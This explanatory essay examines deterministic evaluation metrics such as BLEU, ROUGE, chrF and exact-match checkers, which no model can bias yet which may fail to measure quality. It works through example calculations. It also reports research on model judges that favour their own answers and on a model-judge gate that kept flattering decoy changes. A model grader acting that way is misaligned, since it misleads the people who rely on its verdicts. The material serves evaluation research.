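# Evaluation metrics that no model can bias but that fail to measure quality

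## Why a grader that no model can bias may still measure the wrong thing

An evaluation metric is a rule for scoring the output of a computer system. In language technology the output is usually text, such as a translation, a summary, or an answer to a question. Developers use the scores to compare systems, choose which version of a model to release, and sometimes steer training. A single test can involve many thousands of outputs, too many for people to read, so programs do much of the scoring.

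The oldest automatic metrics still in wide use compare an output with a reference, which is a text or answer stored beforehand. BLEU, which researchers at IBM published in 2002 for machine translation, counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that an output shares with one or more human translations. ROUGE, from 2004, does something similar for summaries. Exact match checks whether an answer is identical to the stored one. A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from a longer response and compares it with the reference using string or symbolic rules. All of these are deterministic metrics, which are fixed formulas that use no AI model and return the same score for the same output, reference and settings.

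When a fixed formula turns an output into a score, no AI model's preferences can enter that step. This property, called immunity to model influence here, has become more attractive as language models have taken over much of the grading. Whether to trust the score still depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The quality that an evaluation aims to measure, such as the adequacy of a translation (how much of the original meaning it carries over), is the construct. A grader can be completely immune to model influence and still have no validity, which is the degree to which the scores support the conclusion that someone draws from them about the construct.

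### Three kinds of grader

Researchers usually check other graders against human judgments, but human evaluation is slow and expensive, and its methods vary between studies. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of twenty years of human evaluation that found no shared practice. Researchers defined criteria such as fluency differently or left them undefined, and they gave annotators vague instructions.

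A model judge is a language model prompted to grade outputs. It can interpret meaning, accept a paraphrase and apply a list of criteria. Learned metrics such as COMET are similar, in that they are neural models trained to predict human quality ratings. The third kind of grader is a fixed formula, and people who use one generally know that it captures meaning less well than the other two. The case for fixed formulas starts from distrust of model judges.

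### The circularity worry

A model judge is the same kind of system as those it grades, and sometimes it is one of them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) describe a potential circularity in which a judge favours its own model's answers whatever their clinical quality. They had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question, unlabelled and in random order. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. Because both ranks are for the same answer, writing good answers does not by itself make a model look biased. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average.

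Objective criteria do not remove self-preference bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked model judges questions with checkable answers, such as whether a piece of code passed a particular test, and compared the verdicts with the real results. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time on code, but it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly say that failing code had passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 rarely made this error with other models' code, but it still clearly favored its own.

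Researchers disagree about how much of this is favouritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. The judge often voted for that one too. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty on such questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance. If the paper is right, the main problem is that a judge cannot grade answers to questions it cannot answer itself. It would then accept other models' mistakes as well as its own, which distorts a ranking less than favouritism would.

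Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared pool. Self-preference disappeared in blind tests but returned when the sets were labelled. Judges gave higher scores to any set labelled with their own name, whichever model had picked it. Ansari and colleagues saw a small change in the opposite direction when they revealed the names, so the role of labels remains unsettled. A good marking scheme also seems to help. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small judges with an official exam rubric gave the same scores as the most expensive ones and showed no bias towards their own family of models. Without the rubric, scores were inflated and the judges agreed less with one another.

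Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, go further and argue that the circularity exists even where no bias appears in the data. Their argument assumes a system that treats everything its components return as the same kind of statement, accepts the result of any tool call as an observation, and lets statements from models affect which other statements it accepts. When one model grades another in such a system, the system uses one generated statement to justify another without any new observation of the world. A stronger judge does not solve this, because its verdict is still a generated statement. The conclusion holds only under those assumptions, and it concerns whether the verdicts are justified, so the judge could still be right nearly every time.

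Romanchuk and Bondar's proposed remedy is more relevant to fixed formulas than the theorem itself. They would let a system count two things as observations: readings of the outside world, such as a database query, and deterministic computations on those readings. A BLEU score would qualify as a computation, but it measures the overlap between two texts. Inferring quality from that overlap requires a further rule, which, on their account, someone has to establish from outside.

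### What the users of fixed formulas say for them

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, calls compilers and test suites "the gold standard" because a model cannot change their verdicts through persuasion. An experiment in *Local-First RSI* (2026) supports this. In the experiment, a language model proposed changes to an AI agent and a gate decided which to keep. The experimenters planted decoys, some of them phrased to flatter a grader. A gate that compared the agent's output with a stored result kept none of the decoys in 11 placements. A model judge in the same position kept 8 of the 11, and in all three runs it failed to select the change that was a real improvement. The judge was fairly small, with 32 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the best judges. The finding about the stored comparison is more general, because flattering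 wording cannot affect whether the agent's output matches the stored result.

Repeatability and cost are usually the next reasons for choosing such a metric. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) scores 54 language models against one another with ROUGE and BERTScore, though it acknowledges that model-based scoring agrees better with people. Its reasons for avoiding model judges include their variability, their sensitivity to prompt wording and their "inherent model biases". It adds that 54 models form 1,431 pairs, and that paying for a model to compare them all soon becomes impractical. BERTScore is repeatable and cheap, but it is a slightly odd choice given the concern about bias, because it compares texts using the internal representations of a neural language model.

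Repeatability also depends on using the same settings. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) cites a survey that found inconsistent implementations of metrics and unreported parameters across published work. Two laboratories can therefore calculate different things and report them under the same metric name. The paper recommends that researchers cross-check even deterministic metrics between tools.

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) write that human evaluation is expensive, slow and not objectively reproducible, and that evaluation by models is potentially biased or limited by the evaluator's ability. Their alternative, which they describe as "unbiased", is IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a short program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words".

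### Counting the letter "e"

Suppose a company grades English translations by counting the letter "e", with higher counts earning better grades. This grader has every advantage that users claim for fixed formulas. It costs almost nothing and always gives the same translation the same score, and no model can change that score through flattery or persuasion.

If a source sentence means "The patient must not take aspirin", a translation with those words contains three e's, so it scores three. Leaving out "not" turns the warning into a dangerous instruction, but the score is still three. "Never give the patient aspirin" preserves the warning and scores five. The score therefore doesn't measure whether a translation preserves the meaning.

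Counting letters is worthless for grading translations, but it is about as good a measure as one could have of whether a response followed one of the 25 types of instruction in IFEval, which asks for a given letter to appear a given number of times. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) notes that modern measurement theory treats validity as a property of an interpretation of scores, so whether a letter count is valid depends on what someone concludes from it.

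So whether a model's preferences can enter the score and whether the score tracks the construct are separate questions, and all four combinations occur.

| | The score tracks the construct | The score does not track the construct |
|---|---|---|
| **No model's preferences can enter** | Fixed checks of whether a web agent gave the right answer, in *TimeWarp* (2026) | Counting the letter "e" to grade translations |
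| **A model's preferences can enter** | GPT-5 judging whether code passes its tests: 97% accurate, though far more lenient with its own failures, as Pombal and colleagues found | The small judge in *Local-First RSI*, which kept 8 of 11 decoys and missed the real improvement each time |

*TimeWarp* is a benchmark for web agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on websites. Its fixed checks agreed with a model judge on 99.87% of verdicts, after its developers programmed them to accept harmless differences in how an answer is written. The developers left the two subjective goals to the judge. The evidence for the fixed checks therefore relies on a model, although the developers also compared the judge with human verdicts and found high agreement. A formula can be immune to model bias when it scores answers even if people used a model to validate it.

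The lower left cell matters as much as the upper right. A grader that a model's preferences can bias may still be more accurate than a formula. Replacing it with the formula would then remove the bias but reduce accuracy. Whether to switch depends on how large the bias is and how much error the formula introduces.

### Reliability raises the ceiling on validity

Reliability is the consistency of scores when someone repeats the measurement. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for mental tests, connects it to validity with an inequality:

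|r_xy| ≤ √(r_xx · r_yy)

Here x is the grader's score and y is a criterion, such as human ratings of the same outputs. Their correlation is r_xy, and |r_xy| is its size regardless of sign. The reliabilities of x and y are r_xx and r_yy, each between 0 and 1. Researchers estimate r_xy in a validation study, which compares the grader's scores with human judgments. The comparison can be at segment level, where each data point is one sentence or passage, or at system level, where each point is a system's score over a whole test set.

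Classical test theory splits every observed score into a true score and a random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. If the errors in x and y are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add to the variance of x and y but not to the covariance between them. The observed correlation therefore equals the correlation between the true scores multiplied by √(r_xx · r_yy), where r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of x and y. Since no correlation exceeds 1 in size, the observed correlation cannot exceed √(r_xx · r_yy) in size.

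The phrase "true score" can mislead because it means the average that this instrument would give over many repetitions, which need not be related to quality. For the letter counter, the true score is the number of e's.

Perfect reliability raises the highest correlation a grader can reach but doesn't guarantee a minimum, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.64, a formula that always returns the same score for the same text (r_xx = 1) can correlate with them at up to √0.64, or 0.80. A noisy model judge with a reliability of 0.49 can reach only 0.56. But if the judge's true scores correlate with those of the human raters at 0.9, and the formula's at only 0.3, the observed correlations are about 0.50 for the judge and 0.24 for the formula. The letter counter's maximum is also 0.80, but its actual correlation could easily be zero.

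The other term under the root, r_yy, also limits the correlation. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated language models' responses about mental health, with intraclass correlations (a measure of agreement on numerical ratings) between 0.087 and 0.295. If we take those figures as r_yy, even a grader with no random error could not correlate with the ratings above about 0.29 to 0.54. A low correlation in such a field may be due more to unreliable human ratings than to the metric.

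### What identical rescoring leaves out

A deterministic formula always gives the same input the same score, so passing a test–retest check is uninformative. *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026) handles this correctly. It reports no test–retest coefficient for its deterministic scorer because reproducibility is "exact by construction", and instead offers agreement between five model judges as evidence of reliability. That agreement is more informative, but it reintroduces models into the evaluation, and judges from different companies may share the same mistakes.

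Caban sees a related problem in benchmarks for AI agents. Measuring agreement between raters requires at least two raters who could disagree, but a benchmark that scores with one deterministic rule has only one rater. He therefore leaves the reliability of the judgment undefined, rather than setting it to 1, for three of the four benchmarks he analyzes.

Scores still vary for several reasons when no model does the grading. One is the choice of test questions. A system that answers 70% of 200 questions correctly under exact match has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, if the questions are a random sample from those it might have faced. Rescoring the same 200 answers will never reveal this. Scores also depend on the choice of reference, since two good translators will write different sentences and the same output will overlap more with one than with the other. A system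 may also produce a different output when someone runs it again. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance of benchmark scores into parts that come from the scenario, the generation, the judge and a residual. Replacing the judge with a formula removes the judge's part but leaves the variation from scenarios and generations.

The right value of r_xx therefore depends on the claim. It is 1 for "this output gets this score". It will be lower for "this system translates better than that one", because r_xx then has to cover other sentences and references, and a lower r_xx lowers the ceiling.

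Model judges can also be consistent without being valid. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) draws on about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. It reports that two judges in commercial use had test–retest reliability above 0.95 but also a severe position bias, meaning that the order of the candidate answers affected their verdicts.

### Leaving something out, and letting something in

Testing specialists distinguish two ways a score can fail to measure its construct. It may omit part of the construct (construct under-representation) or respond to something outside it (construct-irrelevant variance). Chehbouni and colleagues list the corresponding requirements as content validity, meaning that the measure captures all relevant aspects of the construct, and discriminant validity, meaning that it does not also pick up other constructs.

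In Caban's example of omission, a checker for "What is the capital of France?" looks for the string "Paris", so it always passes the response "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". The rule checks for a word but omits what the sentence asserts, which produces a false positive, a wrong answer marked correct. Caban writes that such deterministic graders "can be perfectly reliable while being invalid". He also cites a measurement of agreement using kappa, a coefficient on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A substring check reached 0.049 against each of two human annotators, a single model judge reached 0.567, and the two humans reached 0.835 with each other. These figures come from one benchmark and one implementation, so they do not settle how substring checks perform elsewhere, but here the grader that no model can bias did much worse than the model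 judge.

IFEval can fail in the opposite way, with a false negative, where the grader marks a correct answer wrong. One of its instructions asks the model to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting adds asterisks to the raw text, and a plain string comparison marks the instruction as not followed. The check is meant to measure whether the model followed the instruction, but here the formatting determines the result. Zhou and colleagues added a looser score that strips such marks and also tries removing the first or last line. They warn that this score lets in some false positives.

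Experiments can detect both failures. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures a metric's sensitivity by making outputs deliberately worse and recording how often the score drops. It measures stability by rephrasing or reordering outputs without changing their quality and recording how little the score moves. A metric that omits part of the construct will tend to fail on sensitivity, and one that responds to irrelevant features will tend to fail on stability. The letter counter fails both tests on the three aspirin sentences alone.

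Chen and colleagues use a similar pair of quantities, stability and sensitivity, and prove that a grader can combine any level of one with any level of the other. Their extreme case is a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly stable and useless. They then tested seven model judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that changed the correct verdict. To keep the test from being circular, they had only people decide which edits changed the correct verdict.

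All of this assumes that someone has defined the construct, because without a definition nobody can say what a formula leaves out. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or none at all, and slightly under half reported no argument or evidence that they measured it.

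### Two meanings of "bias"

Much of the confusion about fixed formulas comes from two meanings of "bias". In the debate about model judges, it mostly means favouritism, where the judge treats an output differently because of who wrote it or because it resembles the judge's own writing. In measurement theory, it means any systematic error, which is error that goes the same way each time someone repeats the measurement. Chehbouni and colleagues place systematic error under validity and random error under reliability. A fixed formula rules out favouritism by a scoring model, but it can still make other systematic errors. Because rescoring adds no random error, the formula repeats any error it makes on a given output every time.

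Systematic error can favour one system over another even when the grader has no preference. Under IFEval's strict score, GPT-4 followed all the instructions in 76.9% of prompts and Google's PaLM 2 S did so in 43.1%. Under the looser score, GPT-4 rose 2.4 points to 79.3% and PaLM 2 S rose 3.9 points to 47.0%. Some of each gain may be false positives, so the difference does not isolate the strict check's error, but it does show that the treatment of asterisks and opening lines affects PaLM 2 S's score more than GPT-4's. IFEval is unbiased in the sense that no grading model can favour a system, but it still has systematic error, as Zhou and colleagues' discussion of false negatives makes clear.

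*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends deterministic checks "wherever a deterministic check exists" and model judges for criteria that no program can verify, such as the clarity of documentation. This is sensible when the question is whether code compiles, because the compiler determines the answer. The same trust is misplaced when someone uses a formula such as word overlap to check quality. The formula is as hard to bias as the compiler, but it computes something other than quality, so its result doesn't settle whether the output is good.

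In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) cites a test in which the best language model scored only 11% at finding faults in the records of AI agents, and takes this as a reason to prefer a deterministic check based on a fixed schema. The low score is a good reason to doubt a model in that job, but showing that the schema lists the right things requires separate evidence.

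More data will not remove a systematic error either. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model judge that is consistently too generous to some systems remains so however many scenarios the evaluator adds. They rotate several judges over the scenarios so that the judges' average offsets cancel. An evaluator with a single fixed formula can't do this, and scoring ten times as many outputs only gives a more precise estimate of a score with the same error. To find the error, the evaluator has to compare the scores with something outside the formula, usually human ratings of the same outputs.

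## How BLEU, chrF and ROUGE compute a score, and what they cannot see

An evaluator can predict some of a metric's errors from its formula, before collecting any human ratings. Suppose a translator's reference is "the drug did not improve the patient's symptoms", and two systems translate the same source. Candidate A is "the drug did improve the patient's symptoms", which drops one word and reverses the meaning. Candidate B is "the medicine brought the patient no relief", which keeps the meaning but uses mostly different words. The calculations below count "patient's" as one word unless noted, so the reference has eight words and each candidate has seven.

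### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues proposed BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", to stand in for human judges when developers need quick or frequent evaluations. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) gives the example of monitoring small changes during development. *BLEU Deconstructed* (Song, Cohn and Specia, 2013) points out that the designers had long documents and several references per sentence in mind. Researchers very often score single sentences against one reference instead.

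The calculation starts with precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Plain precision is easy to exploit. *Evaluation of Machine Translation and its Evaluation* (Turian, Shen and Melamed, 2003) notes that an output containing only the word "the" has a precision of 1. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that an n-gram can match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If there are several references, the limit comes from the one that contains the n-gram most often. The drug reference contains "the" twice, so an output of "the" written seven times would have an unclipped precision of 7/7 and a clipped precision of 2/7.

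For n-grams of length n, the clipped precision is:

p_n = (clipped matches of length n) / (n-grams of length n in the candidate)

All seven words of candidate A occur in the reference, so p₁ = 7/7. To count longer n-grams, we can split A into two unbroken runs of matching words, "the drug did" and "improve the patient's symptoms". The first run contains two bigrams (two-word sequences) and one trigram. The second contains three bigrams, two trigrams and one 4-gram. So five of A's six bigrams, three of its five trigrams and one of its four 4-grams match. The n-grams that don't match all cross the gap where "not" should be. BLEU never compares the positions of words, but word order still affects the score because a long run contributes matches at several lengths, which Turian and colleagues describe as double-counting.

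Candidate B shares only its two instances of "the" with the reference. Its precisions are 2/7, 0/6, 0/5 and 0/4.

BLEU combines the four precisions with a geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product, and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

For A, the product is 1 × 0.833 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.125, and its fourth root is 0.595. For B, the product is zero.

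The penalty is necessary because precision ignores whatever the candidate leaves out. The fragment "improve the patient's symptoms" has four perfect precisions. Recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate contains, would expose the omission, but it is hard to define when there are several references, because no good translation contains all the words of all of them. BLEU compares lengths instead. If c is the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference, then:

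BP = 1 if c > r
BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

The four-word fragment gets a penalty of e^(1 − 8/4), or 0.368. Candidate A gets e^(1 − 8/7), or 0.867, which brings its BLEU score to about 0.515. Many papers multiply the score by 100 and would report 51.5. Candidate B leaves out none of the meaning, but it gets the same penalty for its length, and its score is 0.

### From one sentence to a corpus, and back

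BLEU is computed over a whole corpus. It sums the matches and the n-gram totals over all sentences before dividing, and it applies the brevity penalty once, to the total lengths. If A and B formed a two-sentence test set, the pooled precisions would be 9/14, 5/12, 3/10 and 1/8, and the corpus score would be 0.274, whereas the average of the two sentence scores is 0.258. Pooling gives long sentences more influence and lets extra length in one sentence offset missing length in another.

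Pooling also hides a weakness of the geometric mean: a single zero precision makes the whole score zero. In a large test set, some 4-gram nearly always matches. A single sentence often has no matching trigrams or 4-grams, so a good translation can score the same as gibberish. The usual remedy is smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive numbers. Song and colleagues describe one method that adds a constant α to the numerator and denominator of each precision, but they warn that it is unclear what value of α is reasonable.

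The choice of smoothing greatly changes candidate B's score, which is 0 without smoothing, 0.034 with α = 0.1 and 0.178 with α = 1. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) introduced SacreBLEU, a scoring program that uses exponential smoothing by default. This method counts the first zero as half a match, the next as a quarter and the next as an eighth, which gives B a score of 0.068. A sentence-level BLEU score near the bottom of the scale therefore depends largely on the smoothing method.

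### ROUGE

ROUGE has "understudy" in its name too, and it came from the same shortage of human time. In 2004 Lin, in *ROUGE*, estimated that even a simple manual evaluation of the summaries in one large annual comparison would take more than 3,000 hours. The name covers a family of measures. ROUGE-N is an n-gram recall:

ROUGE-N = (matching n-grams) / (n-grams in the reference)

ROUGE differs from BLEU mainly in its denominator. A summary has to cover the important content, and recall measures how much of the reference it covers. But recall alone never penalizes extra words, so a text containing the entire vocabulary would have perfect ROUGE-1 recall. Many papers therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Candidate A has a ROUGE-1 recall of 7/8 and a precision of 7/7, so its F1 is 0.933. Candidate B has a recall of 2/8 and a precision of 2/7, so its F1 is 0.267.

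ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has m words and the candidate has n, then:

R = LCS / m
P = LCS / n
ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

The parameter β controls how much recall counts relative to precision. At β = 1 the formula is F1. In the official evaluations of that period, β was so large that only recall mattered.

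Lin illustrates the advantage of ROUGE-L with the reference "police killed the gunman". Under ROUGE-2, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" score the same, because each has one matching bigram. ROUGE-L ranks them correctly, giving the first 0.75 and the second 0.5, but 0.5 is still a substantial score for a summary that reverses who killed whom. In the drug example, ROUGE-L does no better than ROUGE-1. Deleting a word leaves the others in order, so all of candidate A is a subsequence of the reference, and both metrics give it 0.933.

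### chrF

Maja Popović proposed chrF in 2015 for machine translation. It works like an F-score on words, except that it counts runs of characters. For each length from one to six characters, it calculates the precision and the recall of the candidate's character n-grams. It then averages the six precisions into chrP and the six recalls into chrR, and combines them:

chrF = (1 + β²) × chrP × chrR / (β² × chrP + chrR)

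The usual version, chrF2, sets β = 2, which weights recall more heavily than precision. A variant, chrF++, also counts single words and word bigrams, according to Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, a documentation page for translation software.

Character n-grams give partial credit when two words share a stem. This helps in languages with many word endings, because a word-based formula counts a word with the wrong ending as completely wrong. Candidate B benefits slightly, because "the patient" matches the start of "the patient's". With spaces ignored, as is normal for chrF, B has an average precision of 0.334 and an average recall of 0.299, for a chrF2 of 0.306. Candidate A has an average precision of 0.925 and an average recall of 0.851, for a chrF2 of 0.865.

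The table adds a third candidate, the word "the" written seven times.

| Formula | A (reverses the meaning) | B (keeps the meaning) | "the" seven times |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, unsmoothed | 0.515 | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU, exponential smoothing | 0.515 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| ROUGE-1, F1 | 0.933 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| ROUGE-2, F1 | 0.769 | 0 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.933 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| chrF2 | 0.865 | 0.306 | 0.099 |

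Every formula scores the dangerous translation far higher than the safe one. All the word-based formulas also give the safe translation the same score as a string of seven articles, though chrF gives those two different scores.

### Every word has the same weight

ROUGE-1 gives the same F1, 0.933, whether the omitted word is "not" or the second "the". BLEU scores the two omissions differently because of where the missing word stood. A gap in the middle of a sentence breaks more of the longer n-grams than a gap near the end, so dropping "not" gives 0.515 and dropping the second "the" gives 0.613. Dropping "improve", which leaves the sentence without a main verb, also gives 0.515, because "improve" is as far from the end of the reference as "not" is from the beginning. In chrF, longer words have more weight, so "not" counts less than "symptoms".

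Negations, numbers and names are often short, but getting a single one wrong can make a translation unusable. Callison-Burch and colleagues cite an extension of BLEU that gives more weight to rarer, more informative words. This may not help with negations, because "not" is one of the most common words in English.

These metrics can also miss errors in word order. "The patient's symptoms did not improve the drug" is nonsense, but it contains the same eight words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is a perfect 1. Its BLEU score is 0.541, higher than A's, because it keeps several short runs of words from the reference and, at eight words, avoids the brevity penalty.

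### No credit for a paraphrase

The formulas match strings, so "medicine" counts as no closer to "drug" than any other word. An unmatched word adds nothing to the score, so replacing it with another unmatched word changes nothing. If we change candidate B to "the medicine brought the patient great relief", the meaning reverses but every BLEU and ROUGE score in the table stays the same. Callison-Burch and colleagues make this point with a real system output in which "when" and "taken" matched none of the references, so "black" and "helicopters" could have replaced them without changing the score.

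They also give two real translations, from a 2005 evaluation, of a sentence saying that an Iranian minister would boycott a conference. One translation garbled the sentence and lost the boycott. The other said he "will not attend" and used "interfering" where the reference had "meddling". The two had similar numbers of matching n-grams: 27 single words, 20 bigrams, 15 trigrams and 10 4-grams for the garbled version, against 24, 19, 15 and 12 for the good one. On five-point scales, two judges gave the garbled translation 3 and 2 for adequacy and the good one 5 and 4.

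The standard remedy is to add references, since each one adds another acceptable wording. If a second translator wrote candidate B word for word, B's BLEU score would rise from 0 to 1. But A's score would also rise, from 0.515 to 0.595, even though A contradicts the new reference as clearly as the first. With several references, BLEU uses the reference length closest to the candidate's, and the second reference has seven words, like A, so A no longer gets a brevity penalty. A candidate can also combine matches from different references. Callison-Burch and colleagues describe a possible output that contains both "carry" and "take", which two references had used as alternative translations of the same source word.

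### No check against the source

All of these formulas compare the candidate with the reference and ignore the source text. If the original had said that the drug worked, and the reference translator had inserted "not" by mistake, candidate A would be the correct translation and would still score 0.515. In a summary, an invented detail counts the same as a true detail that the reference omits, as long as neither matches any words in the reference. A high score is therefore evidence of accuracy only if the reference is accurate and accurate outputs tend to resemble it.

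### How many sentences share one score

Callison-Burch and colleagues put a number on how much BLEU leaves open. They mark every place in a candidate where two neighbouring words do not form a matching bigram. Cutting the sentence at those places produces blocks, and no matching n-gram crosses a cut. Someone can therefore shuffle the blocks into any order without losing a match, and since the length stays the same, the brevity penalty does too. A candidate with k words and b matching bigrams has k − b blocks, which gives:

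(k − b)! possible orders

Their example has 18 words and 10 matching bigrams, so its words can be put in 8!, or 40,320, orders that score at least as high. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken". For some longer sentences from one of the best systems of 2005, there were more than 10^73 such orders. A new order may also happen to create extra matches and raise the score.

Candidate A has seven words and five matching bigrams, so it divides into two blocks that can go in either order. Swapping them gives "improve the patient's symptoms the drug did", which also has a BLEU score of 0.515. Candidate B has no matching bigrams, so its words can be arranged in 2,520 distinct orders, all with the same BLEU score, with or without smoothing.

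The argument has limits, which its authors partly acknowledge by calling it a theoretical point. The shuffled sentences are artificial, and no reasonable system would produce most of them. The number of possible orders also falls as a translation gets closer to the reference, so the argument applies less to outputs that follow the reference closely than to those of 2005. But even a good free translation has many mismatches with the reference, and B shows that a fluent, correct sentence can have a large number of possible orders. The argument establishes that a BLEU score alone cannot separate a good translation from a very large number of bad ones. Comparisons with human ratings are needed to show how often real systems produce bad translations that score as well as good ones.

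How the score is used also matters. When an evaluator compares two versions of one system over thousands of sentences, lucky and unlucky wordings may cancel out, because both versions tend to phrase things in the same way. This is much less likely when one system translates literally and the other paraphrases. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore accept BLEU for tracking broad changes to a single system and for comparing systems built on similar principles. They advise against using it to compare very different kinds of system or to detect improvements in something the formula models badly. Better handling of negation is a clear example of such an improvement.

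### The same name can mean different calculations

BLEU is a fixed formula, but its scores are repeatable only under the same settings. Post calls it "a constellation of parameterized methods", whose parameters include the number of references, the maximum n-gram length, the length penalty calculation and the smoothing. On one English–Finnish test, the same system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two.

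In practice, tokenization, the step that divides a text into the units that the formula counts, causes the most trouble. Some tokenizers split "patient's" into "patient" and "'s", which gives the reference nine units and candidate A eight. A's BLEU score then rises from 0.515 to 0.610 without any change to the translation, because the run of matching words after the gap is one unit longer.

The effect is smaller over a whole test set, but still large enough to matter. Post scored one translation system's output in twelve language directions, preparing the text in several common ways. The gap between the lowest and highest scores averaged about 1 point on the 100-point scale. It was widest for German to English, where the same translations scored 31.2 with one tokenizer and 33.0 with another. Ignoring capitalization added another 1.2 points to the higher score. Many papers of the time reported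 improvements smaller than these differences.

Mistakes in preparing the reference can be worse. Older systems often replaced rare words with a single "unknown" symbol. If a researcher accidentally did the same to the reference, the symbols would match, and the English–Finnish score in this test would have risen from 22.2 to 25.4. Post admits to a similar error, which shifted scores by half a point in an early version of his work. Readers usually can't detect such problems. Of seven influential translation papers he checked, four did not make their configuration clear, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Even the test set can be ambiguous, since the popular English–German set from 2014 exists in two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004.

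SacreBLEU deals with most of this by handling the reference itself. It downloads the standard test sets, applies its own tokenization to both output and reference, and prints a short string that records the settings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a large annual comparison of translation metrics, gives its BLEU settings as `nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|v:2.3.1`. This specifies one reference, capital letters kept, no adjustment of the n-gram length for short sentences, the 13a tokenizer, exponential smoothing and version 2.3.1 of the program. The study used other tokenizers for translation into Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so its BLEU scores for Japanese and Czech come from different calculations. chrF needs no word tokenizer, but its string still has to record the n-gram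 length, the value of β and whether spaces count.

ROUGE also has options that change the score. Lin tested it on the original text, on text with the word endings stripped, and on text without stopwords, which are very common words such as "the". Many stopword lists include "not". Removing "the", "did" and "not" from the drug example reduces both the reference and candidate A to "drug improve patient's symptoms", so A scores a perfect 1. With several references, users can either take the best score or follow Lin's software, which leaves out each reference in turn, takes the best score among the rest, and averages the results. If candidate B's wording served as a second reference, A's ROUGE-1 F1 would be 0.933 by the first method and 0.610 by the second.

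Some ROUGE software also computes scores incorrectly. Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE and found that most omitted settings needed to reproduce their scores. It reports that thousands of papers used nonstandard packages with defects that produce incorrect scores. Because papers seldom cite the software they used, it is nearly impossible to tell which published scores are correct. Comparing results from different tools, as *LLM-FACETS* recommends, could reveal such errors, and so could calculating a score by hand.

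## How exact match and rule-based answer checkers decide, and where they err

BLEU and ROUGE work poorly because a good translation or summary can be worded in many ways. A short answer, such as a name, a number or a formula, can vary less, so evaluators often drop partial credit and check only whether the answer is right. A program then has to decide whether two different strings are the same answer. It often gets this wrong, usually by rejecting an answer that a person would accept.

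### Extract, normalize, compare

Suppose the stored answer is "1/2" and a model's response ends with "so the probability is 0.5." A rule-based checker extracts "0.5", removes irrelevant differences such as extra spaces from both answers, and compares them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors by automatic graders and list string rules, numerical tolerances and symbolic comparison as the usual methods. A string rule would reject "0.5", while the other two can accept it.

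A checker can accept a wrong answer because of how it extracts the answer from the response, which may mention the right number before reaching a wrong conclusion. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested several versions of a checker on 120 wrong answers to mathematics problems. The version that took the first number in the response accepted 100 of them. Requiring a marker for the final answer reduced this to 28, and a stricter numerical comparison reduced it to zero. The paper uses fuzzing, which feeds a program awkward inputs to provoke errors, so these rates don't measure how often the checkers err on ordinary responses.

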